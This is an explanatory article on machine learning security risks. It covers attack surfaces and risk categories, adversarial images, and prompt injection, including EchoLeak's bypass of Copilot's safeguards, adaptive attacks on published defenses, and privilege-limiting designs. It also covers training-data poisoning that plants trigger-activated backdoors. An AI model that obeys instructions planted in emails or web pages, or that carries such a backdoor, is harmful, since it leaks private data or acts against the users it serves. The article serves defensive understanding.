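# How machine learning creates new attack surfaces and social risks without deliberate misuse

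## Attack surfaces, misuse, accidents and structural risk

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers collect examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's answers fit the examples. Spam filters, the software that lets a car read road signs, and language models are all made this way. Developers train language models on large amounts of text, and the models produce text, code or commands. Much of the worry about such systems concerns people who deliberately abuse them, for instance to write scams. Another concern is that a system can leave people less safe even when everyone who builds and uses it means well.

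Whether a given machine learning system creates new attack surfaces and social risks without deliberate misuse depends on what it adds to existing dangers. Describing this precisely requires some terms, most of them from computer security.

### What an attacker can reach

Security engineers use the term *attack surface* for all the points where an outsider can send something into a system, get something out of it, or influence what it does. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) divides this surface into three parts. Entry and exit points are the pieces of a program's code that take in data from outside or send it out. Channels are the connections, such as network sockets, through which an outsider reaches that code. Untrusted data items are stored data, such as files, cookies and database records, that the outsider and the system share. They are included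 because an attacker who never connects to a program can still write to a file that the program later reads.

From these definitions, Manadhata and Wing prove that if two systems differ only in that one has extra items on its attack surface, every potential attack on the system with the smaller surface is also a potential attack on the other, which has at least one more. A feature that opens a new way in can therefore only add potential attacks. The term "potential attack" is broad here, covering any run of the system in which data crosses the boundary. They add that a large surface does not imply many flaws. It means that an attacker will probably need less effort to exploit whatever flaws exist, and will do more damage.

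Some evidence links the size of a system's attack surface to its vulnerability. Michael Howard of Microsoft and two colleagues compared seven versions of Windows by counting and weighting twenty features that attackers had often used. Windows Server 2003 had the smallest attack surface, and the ranking fit how susceptible the versions had been to worms such as Code Red and Nimda. However, the researchers used their own judgment to set the weights.

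A *vulnerability*, or security flaw, is a weakness in a system that an attacker could use. An attacker who takes over part of a program gains whatever access that part had. A flaw therefore does little damage in code with few rights, but the same flaw in code that runs with administrator rights can give the attacker control of the whole machine. The rule of *least privilege* limits this damage by giving a program only the access its task needs.

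An attack surface describes a system but not its attackers. The *threat model* specifies which attacker goals and capabilities the defenders mean to protect against. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of machine learning security, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) illustrate the difference with a model that monitors a network for intruders. An insider with a copy of the model and an eavesdropper with only traffic records face the same attack surface, but the insider is a much stronger opponent. A claim that a system is secure therefore has no clear meaning unless it specifies a threat model.

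### How a trained model differs from an ordinary program

An ordinary program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. A trained model is a function, usually written h_θ(x). An input x goes in, the computer combines it with a set of numbers θ (the parameters, or weights), and an output comes out. Nobody writes θ by hand. Developers start with n examples, each an input x paired with the right answer y, and search for the θ that makes the average error on them as small as possible:

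average error = (1/n) × [loss(h_θ(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(h_θ(xₙ), yₙ)]

The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the right one. Developers then measure accuracy on other examples they set aside.

According to Papernot and colleagues, this procedure will probably bring a model's average error close to the lowest that its type of model could reach, provided that later inputs come from the same source as the training examples, there are enough examples, and the search goes well. This applies only to the average, so a model can be right 99 times in 100 and still be wrong on every member of some rare group of inputs. That may be fine for ordinary users, who seldom send anything from the rare group, but an attacker looks for that group and sends only inputs from it.

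Such faults are hard to check for in advance because there is little to check against. Manadhata and Wing treat a vulnerability as an error that an attacker can exploit, and an error as a departure from the software's specification. For a conventional product, the specification can be concrete. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes how laboratories certify products under the Common Criteria, an international security standard. A vendor's document lists twelve cipher suites (combinations of encryption methods), and the evaluator connects to the device, tries them, and finds only nine. A machine learning component has no such list. Its behavior is a learned function, testers have to discover its failures, and Patel finds it unclear what a security requirement for a classifier should even assert. "The car recognizes every stop sign" is not a usable requirement because nobody can write down which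 arrangements of pixels are stop signs, which is why the engineers trained a model in the first place.

*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) goes further and suggests that faults are so common in learning systems because specifications are missing. That may slightly overstate the contrast with ordinary software, since Manadhata and Wing concede that programmers rarely write formal specifications for it either. Still, a person can read an ordinary program's source code, while Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that it is often difficult to work out why a model fails.

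Repairing a model also differs from repairing ordinary software. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), which compares software with language models, notes that most software patches change only a few lines and reach users through app stores and automatic updaters. A model has no faulty line to edit, because its behavior on any one input depends on a great many weights that also produce its behavior on every other input. Developers can train it further or add filters, then test again. According to Sinha and colleagues, many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix; researchers have studied altered images that fool image classifiers for over a decade and made little progress. Sinha and colleagues add that conventional computing has a few incurable flaws of its own, such as Spectre, a weakness in modern processors. Machine learning is unusual in how many such flaws it has.

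*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined AI vendors' policies on flaws that outsiders report. Seven vendors declined reports where the supposed attack was expected model behavior. Other policies excluded problems that nobody could reproduce consistently or that, in OpenAI's words, "cannot be fixed directly."

### Where outsiders touch the pipeline

A model is one part of a pipeline that runs from the data developers collect to the real-world effects of the model's output. The table shows this pipeline for Papernot and colleagues' network intrusion detector.

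| Stage | What happens | How an outsider can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Developers gather records of normal and hostile traffic | Slip false or altered records in among the real ones |
| Training | A procedure fits the weights to the records, once or continuously | If the model keeps learning in use, send traffic that shifts it little by little |
| Input | The system turns live traffic into numbers the model can read | Disguise hostile traffic so that it looks harmless |
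| Output | The model labels the traffic, often with a degree of confidence | Send many probes and learn from the labels how the model decides |
| Action | The system blocks the sender, or a person steps in | Provoke false alarms, so that the system shuts out legitimate senders |

Few of these routes require breaking in. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and classifies seven of them as not violating access controls in the traditional sense. The attacker sends the system an image or a question, as a legitimate user would, so passwords and firewalls don't help much. In one example, researchers rebuilt a commercial service's credit-risk model in under ten minutes by sending it 1,150 queries.

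The servers, databases and web pages around a model keep the flaws they had before. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) attribute the new attack routes to the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning and describe them as going beyond the threats to traditional software. In Manadhata and Wing's terms, adding a model to an existing product enlarges the attack surface unless the developers remove something else at the same time.

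### What "without deliberate misuse" means

Writers on AI policy commonly sort risks by how the harm comes about. *Misuse risk* comes from people who use a technology to do harm. *Accident risk* comes from a system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend. *Structural risk* comes from the way a technology changes people's incentives and circumstances. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed this structural perspective in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because a technology can do damage even when it works as designed and nobody abuses it.

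Other classifications cut the field up slightly differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that over 100 experts helped to produce, use the headings malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. By systemic risks they mean those that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and their two examples are effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. That is close to structural risk without being the same, since a handful of military systems could change how rival states behave long before anything is widespread. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in yet another sense, for general-purpose models that could do harm on a large scale.)

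An attack on a well-meant system fits awkwardly into any of these schemes, because the attacker means harm but the person who built or runs the system does not. Suppose a clinic installs an email assistant, a language model that reads incoming messages, drafts replies and can look up patients' records. The clinic and the events described below are invented.

An outsider might email a clinic text that makes its AI assistant forward a patient's file. This is a *prompt injection*, text placed where a language model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The outsider intends harm, but the clinic and the assistant's maker do not, and without the assistant the email would have been just a strange message. By contrast, when a swindler uses a language model to write more convincing lies, the system's user is the wrongdoer. That is the kind of misuse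 that the phrase "without deliberate misuse" excludes.

In another version, with no attacker, the assistant confuses two patients with the same surname and sends one of them the other's test results. Siva Kumar and colleagues call failures like this unintentional and separate them from those an adversary causes. Vassilev and colleagues leave unintentional failures out of their report, so someone who read only the literature on attacks would miss them.

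Or the assistant may work perfectly, answering patients within a minute. A neighboring clinic, where a nurse checks every reply, begins to lose patients to the faster clinic and drops the check to keep up. Its patients are now a little less safe because of the assistant, even though they never used it and it made no mistakes.

A single incident may belong to more than one of the three situations. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online forum post, argues that structure is a way of looking at any risk rather than a separate category, so an accident can have structural causes. A comment beneath the post borrows a finer scale from the law, which runs from intent through a known side effect, a known chance of a side effect (recklessness) and a chance that one should have known about (negligence) to pure accident. "Without deliberate misuse" excludes only intent. The phrase covers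 both a vendor who sells the assistant knowing that strangers' emails can steer it and a vendor who had no way to know, though few people would blame them equally.

### Putting numbers on "less safe"

Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, adopt the definition of risk from the International Organization for Standardization: the consequence of an event combined with its likelihood. For attacks that happen many times a year, a simple formula captures this:

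expected yearly loss = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose that before buying the assistant, the clinic faces 1,000 fraudulent emails and other attempted attacks a year. If 0.1% succeed and each success costs $50,000, the expected annual loss is 1,000 × 0.1% × $50,000 = $50,000. After the purchase, attackers also make 200 attempts a year on the assistant itself, and 2% succeed. That adds 200 × 2% × $50,000 = $200,000, for a total of $250,000. The expected loss is now five times what it was, even though the old defenses work as well as before and nobody at the clinic has done anything wrong.

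The assistant might make the clinic safer in other ways, for example by spotting fraudulent emails that a tired receptionist would miss. But even if it stopped all the old attacks, it would save only $50,000, and the clinic would still be worse off. In that best case, the clinic would break even only if the chance of success against the assistant fell from 2% to 0.5%. Least privilege instead reduces the loss from each successful attack. If the assistant could see only the appointment calendar, and a successful attack therefore cost $5,000, the new attempts would add $20,000 in expected losses.

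The formula's least certain input is the chance of success, which depends on the threat model. A figure of 2% may be right for people who copy an attack from a website but far too low for someone who studies the assistant for a month. The inputs also affect each other. Successful attacks attract more attackers, and if the 200 attempts became 1,000 as a result, the loss would rise to $1 million a year.

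The $50,000 covers only the clinic's own losses, perhaps from lost work and legal fees. It leaves out the harm to a patient whose diagnosis ends up in a stranger's hands, so a new system could cut the clinic's expected loss and still leave its patients less safe. Tan and colleagues found that software engineering has long tended to neglect such harms. One established list of twelve software risks has a single entry that concerns users, society or the environment, and a longer list of sixty-four has two.

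## Inputs that take over a model

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make an image-recognition network misclassify it. Researchers call such an altered input an *adversarial example*. The same altered photograph often fooled other networks that the team had trained separately, so an attacker could prepare one on their own network and use it on somebody else's.

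### How small changes add up

A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy gave an explanation, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, that works even for a very simple classifier. Suppose the classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel, x, by a weight, w, and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A positive score means "stop sign" and a negative score means "speed limit". In this example, the image has 10,000 pixels, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. One photograph of a stop sign scores +0.5.

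The attacker now changes every pixel by 0.01, one percent of the brightness range, darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening the rest. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 1, to −0.5, and the classifier reports a speed limit. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by about 0.01. A model can therefore cope well with a dirty lens and still fail against an attacker who knows which way to change each pixel.

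The problem is worse for larger images, because the total effect of the attacker's changes grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the effect of random noise grows only with the square root of that number. Real networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like sums for the same method to work.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers have regularly broken defenses from top conferences with variants of simple, known attacks, which helps explain the slow progress against images altered to fool a model. One approach has given meaningful protection. During training, developers search for the most damaging alterations and teach the model the right answer for each one. This works only for the kind of alteration they searched for, so a model that withstands faint changes to every pixel may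 still misread a sign with a sticker on it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

An adversarial image usually gets an attacker one wrong label. Text can do more, because a language model takes its orders in text.

When a receptionist asks a clinic's email assistant to summarize the morning's messages, the software around the model joins the maker's standing instructions, the receptionist's request and the text of the emails into a *prompt*. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the text, and repeats. If the output has the form of a command, such as a request to look up a patient, the software runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

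Now suppose one of the emails contains an instruction. The model receives it in the same stream as the receptionist's request and may continue the text as though the receptionist had written it. Developers mark the different parts of a prompt and train models to give some parts priority. But the markers are only more tokens, and the priority is learned, so it can fail on unusual inputs.

Security researchers distinguish two forms of this attack. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types to the model, for instance to make a company's chatbot reveal its confidential instructions. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker leaves instructions in text the model will probably read, such as an email, a web page, a calendar entry or the description of an add-on tool. The model then reads them while working for an innocent user, so the attacker never has to use the system. Some researchers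 have hidden requests for a favorable review in their papers, in case the reviewer was a language model.

Programmers have faced a similar problem with databases. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and get the database to run it. The fix is the *parameterized query*, in which the program first sends the command with blanks in it, then supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command.

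*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting prompt injection to be fixed the way SQL injection was. Databases distinguish commands from data, and parameterized queries enforce that distinction. A language model has no such distinction because it only predicts the next token, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix of this kind. The post also cites the history of SQL injection as a reason to worry about the pace of adoption. The problem was known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites, and it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults.

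The telephone network offers a more hopeful precedent. Phone companies once sent their control tones over the same channel as callers' voices, so people could forge the tones. The companies then moved the control signals to a separate channel. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) mentions this as an analogy for what AI developers might do. The paper points out that this is difficult because ordinary language lacks the strict grammar that lets a program tell where an SQL command ends, and because developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

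### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating the problem as a *confused deputy*, a program that an attacker tricks into using access the attacker lacks. For example, an outsider who cannot open a clinic's patient records could email instructions to an assistant that can. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it acts. A language model has no dependable way to make that check, so David C calls it "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore ask what would happen if the attacker had direct use of every tool the model can call.

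An attacker can use a model to steal information when the model has three things: access to private data, exposure to text that outsiders can write, and some way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Each of the three is an ordinary feature that customers want, but removing any one of them stops the theft. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' emails and private files cannot leak the files if it has no way to send anything. Deleting files or redirecting a payment requires only an agent (a language model connected to tools that act on a user's behalf) that reads outside text and has the relevant tool.

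In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found all three in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails and files. They named the flaw EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who can only send an employee an email. The employee does not open an attachment or click a link. When they later ask Copilot an ordinary question about their work, it retrieves the attacker's email together with internal documents. The email's text leads Copilot to put confidential details in its answer, in a form that makes the program displaying the answer send them to the attacker's server.

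Microsoft had put several safeguards in place, including a filter for injected instructions and a rule that removed outside links from answers, but the researchers got past each of them. Copilot could not send email, but the display software automatically fetched certain content from the web, which gave the researchers a way to get data out. A designer who checked only for a "send" function would have missed it.

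Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no customers attacked this way. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection taking data from an AI product in real use, but only researchers are known to have done this. Other researchers showed a related leak in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attack succeeded every time in their repeated tests, and the data left from the AI service's own servers, so a company watching its own computers might not notice.

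### Attackers who adapt

For several years, researchers tested defenses against prompt injection by running a fixed list of attacks against the protected model and reporting the *attack success rate*, the share that worked. This made the defenses look stronger than they were, because real attackers try another wording when one fails and tailor their attacks to the defense if they know which one it is.

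Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defenses against attackers who adapt. Some defenses were meant to stop injections and others to stop users from extracting harmful content, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. Each attack was a loop in which the researchers tried a proposed text on the defended model and the score guided the next proposal. The proposals came from mathematical search using the model's internal workings, a language model trained by trial and error, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote the best attempts, and more than 500 people in an online contest. The researchers allowed generous computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken at all.

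Two of the defenses rely on the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, in case the model has lost track of it. The researchers tested both on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for agents. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. Much the same kinds of attack worked on models with no defense.

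Training and filtering did little better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that screen incoming text, three let through over 90% of attacks and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

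These results assume a strong attacker. For example, when Nasr and colleagues attacked the filters, their search had access to the filter's confidence score for each attempt, which a stranger sending emails would not normally have.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker much less information. The attacker sees only whether an attempt worked, not which defense is running or what the user has asked for. It gets six rounds, and in each one a language model reviews the earlier attempts, guesses why they failed and writes a new one. The paper tested this attack on ten defenses and five models. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the defense PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones.

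The results also depend on the model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate against the same filter rose only from 0% to 4.6%. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attacks almost never worked even without a defense, so any filter would have looked excellent.

Ma and colleagues also grouped the results by how much the user left unspecified. Some requests give every detail, such as changing an address to one the user supplies. Others name the action but leave the details to a document, such as paying the bill in a certain file. In the loosest, the user tells the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list at some web address. With PIGuard running, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the loosest. A filter looks for text that reads like an order, but an attacker's text on a to-do list can pass as one more item. The riskiest requests are also the most natural,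 since people use agents largely to avoid spelling things out.

By the autumn of 2026 the newest models had become much harder to fool. In the Gray Swan Arena, a public contest in which people try to trick agents, fewer than 1% of the attacks that contestants had developed worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report from November, investigates whether this meant the problem was solved.

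Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios in which an agent is given one job, such as booking a tutor, and planted text is meant to make it do something unrelated, such as recording a patient's blood pressure. The unrelated action is usually harmless because the researchers wanted to measure whether a model keeps to the user's instructions, and a model that refuses an obviously malicious request may only be recognizing malice. The attackers were sixteen AI agents in eight teams. They shared notes and a ranking of the best attempts, and each could test 20 texts per scenario, for a total of 320.

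Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks from a copy of itself in 87% of the scenarios when the swarm had 150 tries and in 66% when it had all 320. Every other model resisted less often. At the full budget, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10% of the scenarios, and three Chinese models with downloadable weights resisted in 1%. When older Gemini models did the attacking, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario at 150 tries. A model's good score can therefore drop without any change to the model when better attackers come out.

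The researchers had switched off Google's separate safety filters for these runs, and the swarm received a graded score after each try, so the test was harsher than most real situations. In a smaller comparison with the filters on, a version of the attack broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries against Gemini 3.6 Flash, while an earlier published attack broke 2.

### How often is often enough

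Developers have started to publish their own measurements of how often such attacks succeed. Anthropic reported that improved safeguards for its Claude browser extension, running Claude Opus 4.5, cut the success rate of an attacker who combined many known techniques from 8.0% to 1.4%. In the same post, Anthropic wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune.

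Later models did better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's 2026 figures for Claude Opus 5. Attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and in none of 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic described resistance to prompt injection as the largest improvement in its tests of how safely the model behaves as an agent. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, it would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

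Whether a small rate is small enough depends on how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A success becomes more likely than not after 69 attempts, and the chance reaches 95% after 300. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% lowers the chance for 100 attempts to about 10%, but an attacker who can send 1,000 emails still has a 63% chance.

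In the best case, the clinic's assistant broke even if 0.5% of attacks on it succeeded. At that rate, 200 attempts a year would lead to one success on average, and the chance of at least one would again be about 63%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and published figures suggest that they are not. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred (unrelated to the 63% above). Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for a hundred, which is far too high. VentureBeat reported the same pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface. Attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, or 57.1% with safeguards on. The formula would predict near certainty for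 200 attempts.

Differences between targets probably explain most of the gap. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success against half the systems and no chance against the other half. The average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts on each system will succeed at least once against only about 43% of them. When targets vary like this, applying the formula to the average rate always overestimates the success of repeated attempts.

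A short test can underestimate the risk from an attacker that learns from earlier attempts. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had an adaptive attacker try to extract secret codes from a chatbot's instructions, with ten attempts per round. The attacker got almost nothing for dozens or even hundreds of rounds, then got nearly everything in a single round. The weakest defense failed in round 39, and the strongest defense that relied on the model failed in round 277. A short test would have measured an attack success rate close to zero for most of the defenses, and multiplying that rate by any number of attempts would not have predicted these sudden failures.

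### Limits outside the model

Many security engineers have concluded that the model will sometimes be fooled and that they should restrict what it can do when that happens. David C recommends doing this with ordinary, rule-following code around the model, and repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose content it reads. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email should be able to do only what the clinic would let a stranger do.

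A system called Progent applies least privilege to each command. It draws up a list of permitted actions from the user's request, and ordinary code checks every command against the list. If the receptionist asked for a summary, the list might contain only commands that read data. A command to forward a patient's file would then fail, even if the email had led the model to issue it.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, comes closer to the parameterized query. One model sees only the user's request and writes the plan. Another model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts the values the plan needs. Ordinary code then carries out the plan. It labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may see it, and checks the labels before each action. The outside text arrives after the plan is complete, so it cannot add steps.

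Such defenses have held up better against adaptive attackers so far. The table gives success rates for prompt injection only. The studies used different models and attackers, so figures are comparable within a row but not across rows.

| Defense | Where it acts | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Wording of the prompt | As low as 1% | Over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
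| MetaSecAlign | Training of the model | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Filter on incoming text | 0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| DRIFT | Limits on actions, with a model as part of the check | 2.6% | 6.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| Progent | Limits on actions | 4.2% | 2.6% | Narisetty and colleagues |

The Progent figures come from a June 2026 evaluation by Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that makes security tools for agents. They ran AgentDojo three times on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defense and 4.2% of the time with Progent. An attack designed to make Progent's list-writing model approve the malicious step did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time.

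That evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers wrote a single attack template by hand, and they suspect that disguising the malicious step as routine also made the agent less likely to carry it out. One of the three groups of tasks had no successful attacks even without the defense, so it could not show whether the defense helped. Ma and colleagues' stronger automated attack succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% with no defense. That is still a large reduction, and it held across all three kinds of user request.

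In a narrower setting, Deep and colleagues found one defense that let no leaks through in 15,000 attacks, a fixed filter that blocked any reply containing text from the chatbot's secret instructions. But they counted a leak only when a secret or a run of the original words appeared verbatim, which is nearly what the filter checks for. An altered secret could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. The researchers also work largely for a company that sells this kind of testing.

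These defenses make agents less useful. In the Qwen evaluation, the share of tasks that the agent completed while under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% with Progent, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model. On more capable models, Ma and colleagues found that Progent lowered task completion by at most 7 percentage points when no attack was present, while DRIFT lowered it from 70.2% to 45.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL's designers reported that an agent using it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, against 84% without CaMeL, and used nearly three times as much text. Ma and colleagues rated CaMeL the most effective defense overall, but it also lost the most tasks on four of their five models. PIGuard and a similar filter cut completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, because they also removed harmless text that the agent needed.

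This kind of protection doesn't work for some tasks. If a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting it requests to the calendar, the outsider's text has to influence the action. Designers usually respond by asking the user to approve such steps. But people who approve dozens of steps a day soon stop reading them, and an attacker can write text that persuades the user as well as the model. Data can also be mislabeled from the start, as when a user copies text from a web page into their own request and the system treats it as trusted.

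Limits on an assistant's actions also don't prevent it from writing misleading text. Suppose a hostile email leads the clinic's assistant to misrepresent a patient's message in a summary. The assistant has called no forbidden tool and sent nothing out, so the checking code doesn't block it, and a nurse who trusts the summary may give the wrong advice.

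## Risks in training data and outside components

An outsider can also influence a machine learning system before anyone switches it on. Suppose the company that makes the clinic's email assistant is too small to train a language model, so it downloads one that another developer trained on web pages written by millions of strangers. The company connects the assistant to a third firm's calendar program to book appointments, and installs instructions for insurance forms that a volunteer posted online. All of these people may mean well, but anyone who can alter the web pages, the model file, the calendar program or the instructions can change what the assistant does.

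Developers train models on text written by strangers because they need so much of it. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters, small by today's standards, would need about 260 billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would take almost 1,500 years to read that much, so developers rely on automatic filters to check it.

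### How a document plants a backdoor

*Data poisoning* is tampering with training data to change how the model behaves. Researchers have mostly studied poisoning that creates a *backdoor*. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a *trigger*, such as an odd keyword, and then does what the attacker wants.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report the largest experiments so far in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They tried to train models to produce gibberish when the input contained a certain keyword. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the keyword and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens.

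Training adjusts a language model's weights to make the actual next token more likely. Billions of examples teach the model to continue ordinary sentences sensibly, but almost all the examples containing the keyword are the attacker's, which follow it with random tokens. The model can't predict these, so it gets the lowest error by spreading probability across the whole vocabulary, which makes it produce gibberish. Clean text does little to correct this because it rarely contains the keyword.

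For the same reason, ordinary tests miss the backdoor. Developers test a model on questions in mathematics, law or common sense, and none of the questions contains the keyword that triggers it. Finding the keyword by brute force is impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows a million billion possible three-token triggers.

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers then poisoned the later stage of training, which teaches a model to behave as an assistant, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples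 made little difference to the attack's success.

### A count instead of a percentage

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The table compares that assumption with a fixed count of 250 poisoned documents, which contain 420,000 tokens at an average of 1,680 each. Its last row is a hypothetical training set, far larger than any that Souly and colleagues used.

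| Tokens in the training set | Share that 250 documents make up | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 15 trillion (hypothetical) | 0.0000028% | about 8.9 million |

Larger training sets protect a model if an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the data, because the attacker then has to poison more documents as the dataset grows. If a fixed number of documents is enough, such as 250, the attacker's work stays the same. Meanwhile, the developer collects data from more sources, any of which could contain those documents, and has to find them in a much larger dataset.

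Gibberish is a simple behavior to learn, and nobody knows whether a few hundred poisoned documents would be enough to teach a model something subtler, or to backdoor models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

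Anthropic, which took part in the study, adds that the number of documents was never the attacker's main difficulty. Getting any particular page into a developer's training set is harder, and an attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer. Anthropic also considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to act first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

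### Getting the text into the training set

In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that outsiders could already tamper with training data. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages afresh. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research program on backdoors, describes how an attacker can buy expired domain names from such a list and control what later downloaders receive. Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

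But Wikipedia makes up a tiny part of a modern training set, and the 2023 work didn't follow the planted text through the filters that developers apply. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a much more ordinary route, the comment section, and included the filtering step. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in several open training sets. To avoid harming live sites, they replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages, then ran the copies through a published filtering pipeline.

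Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. The software that turns a web page into plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and filters for form, language and quality then let through 5.5% of what was left. Multiplying these gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

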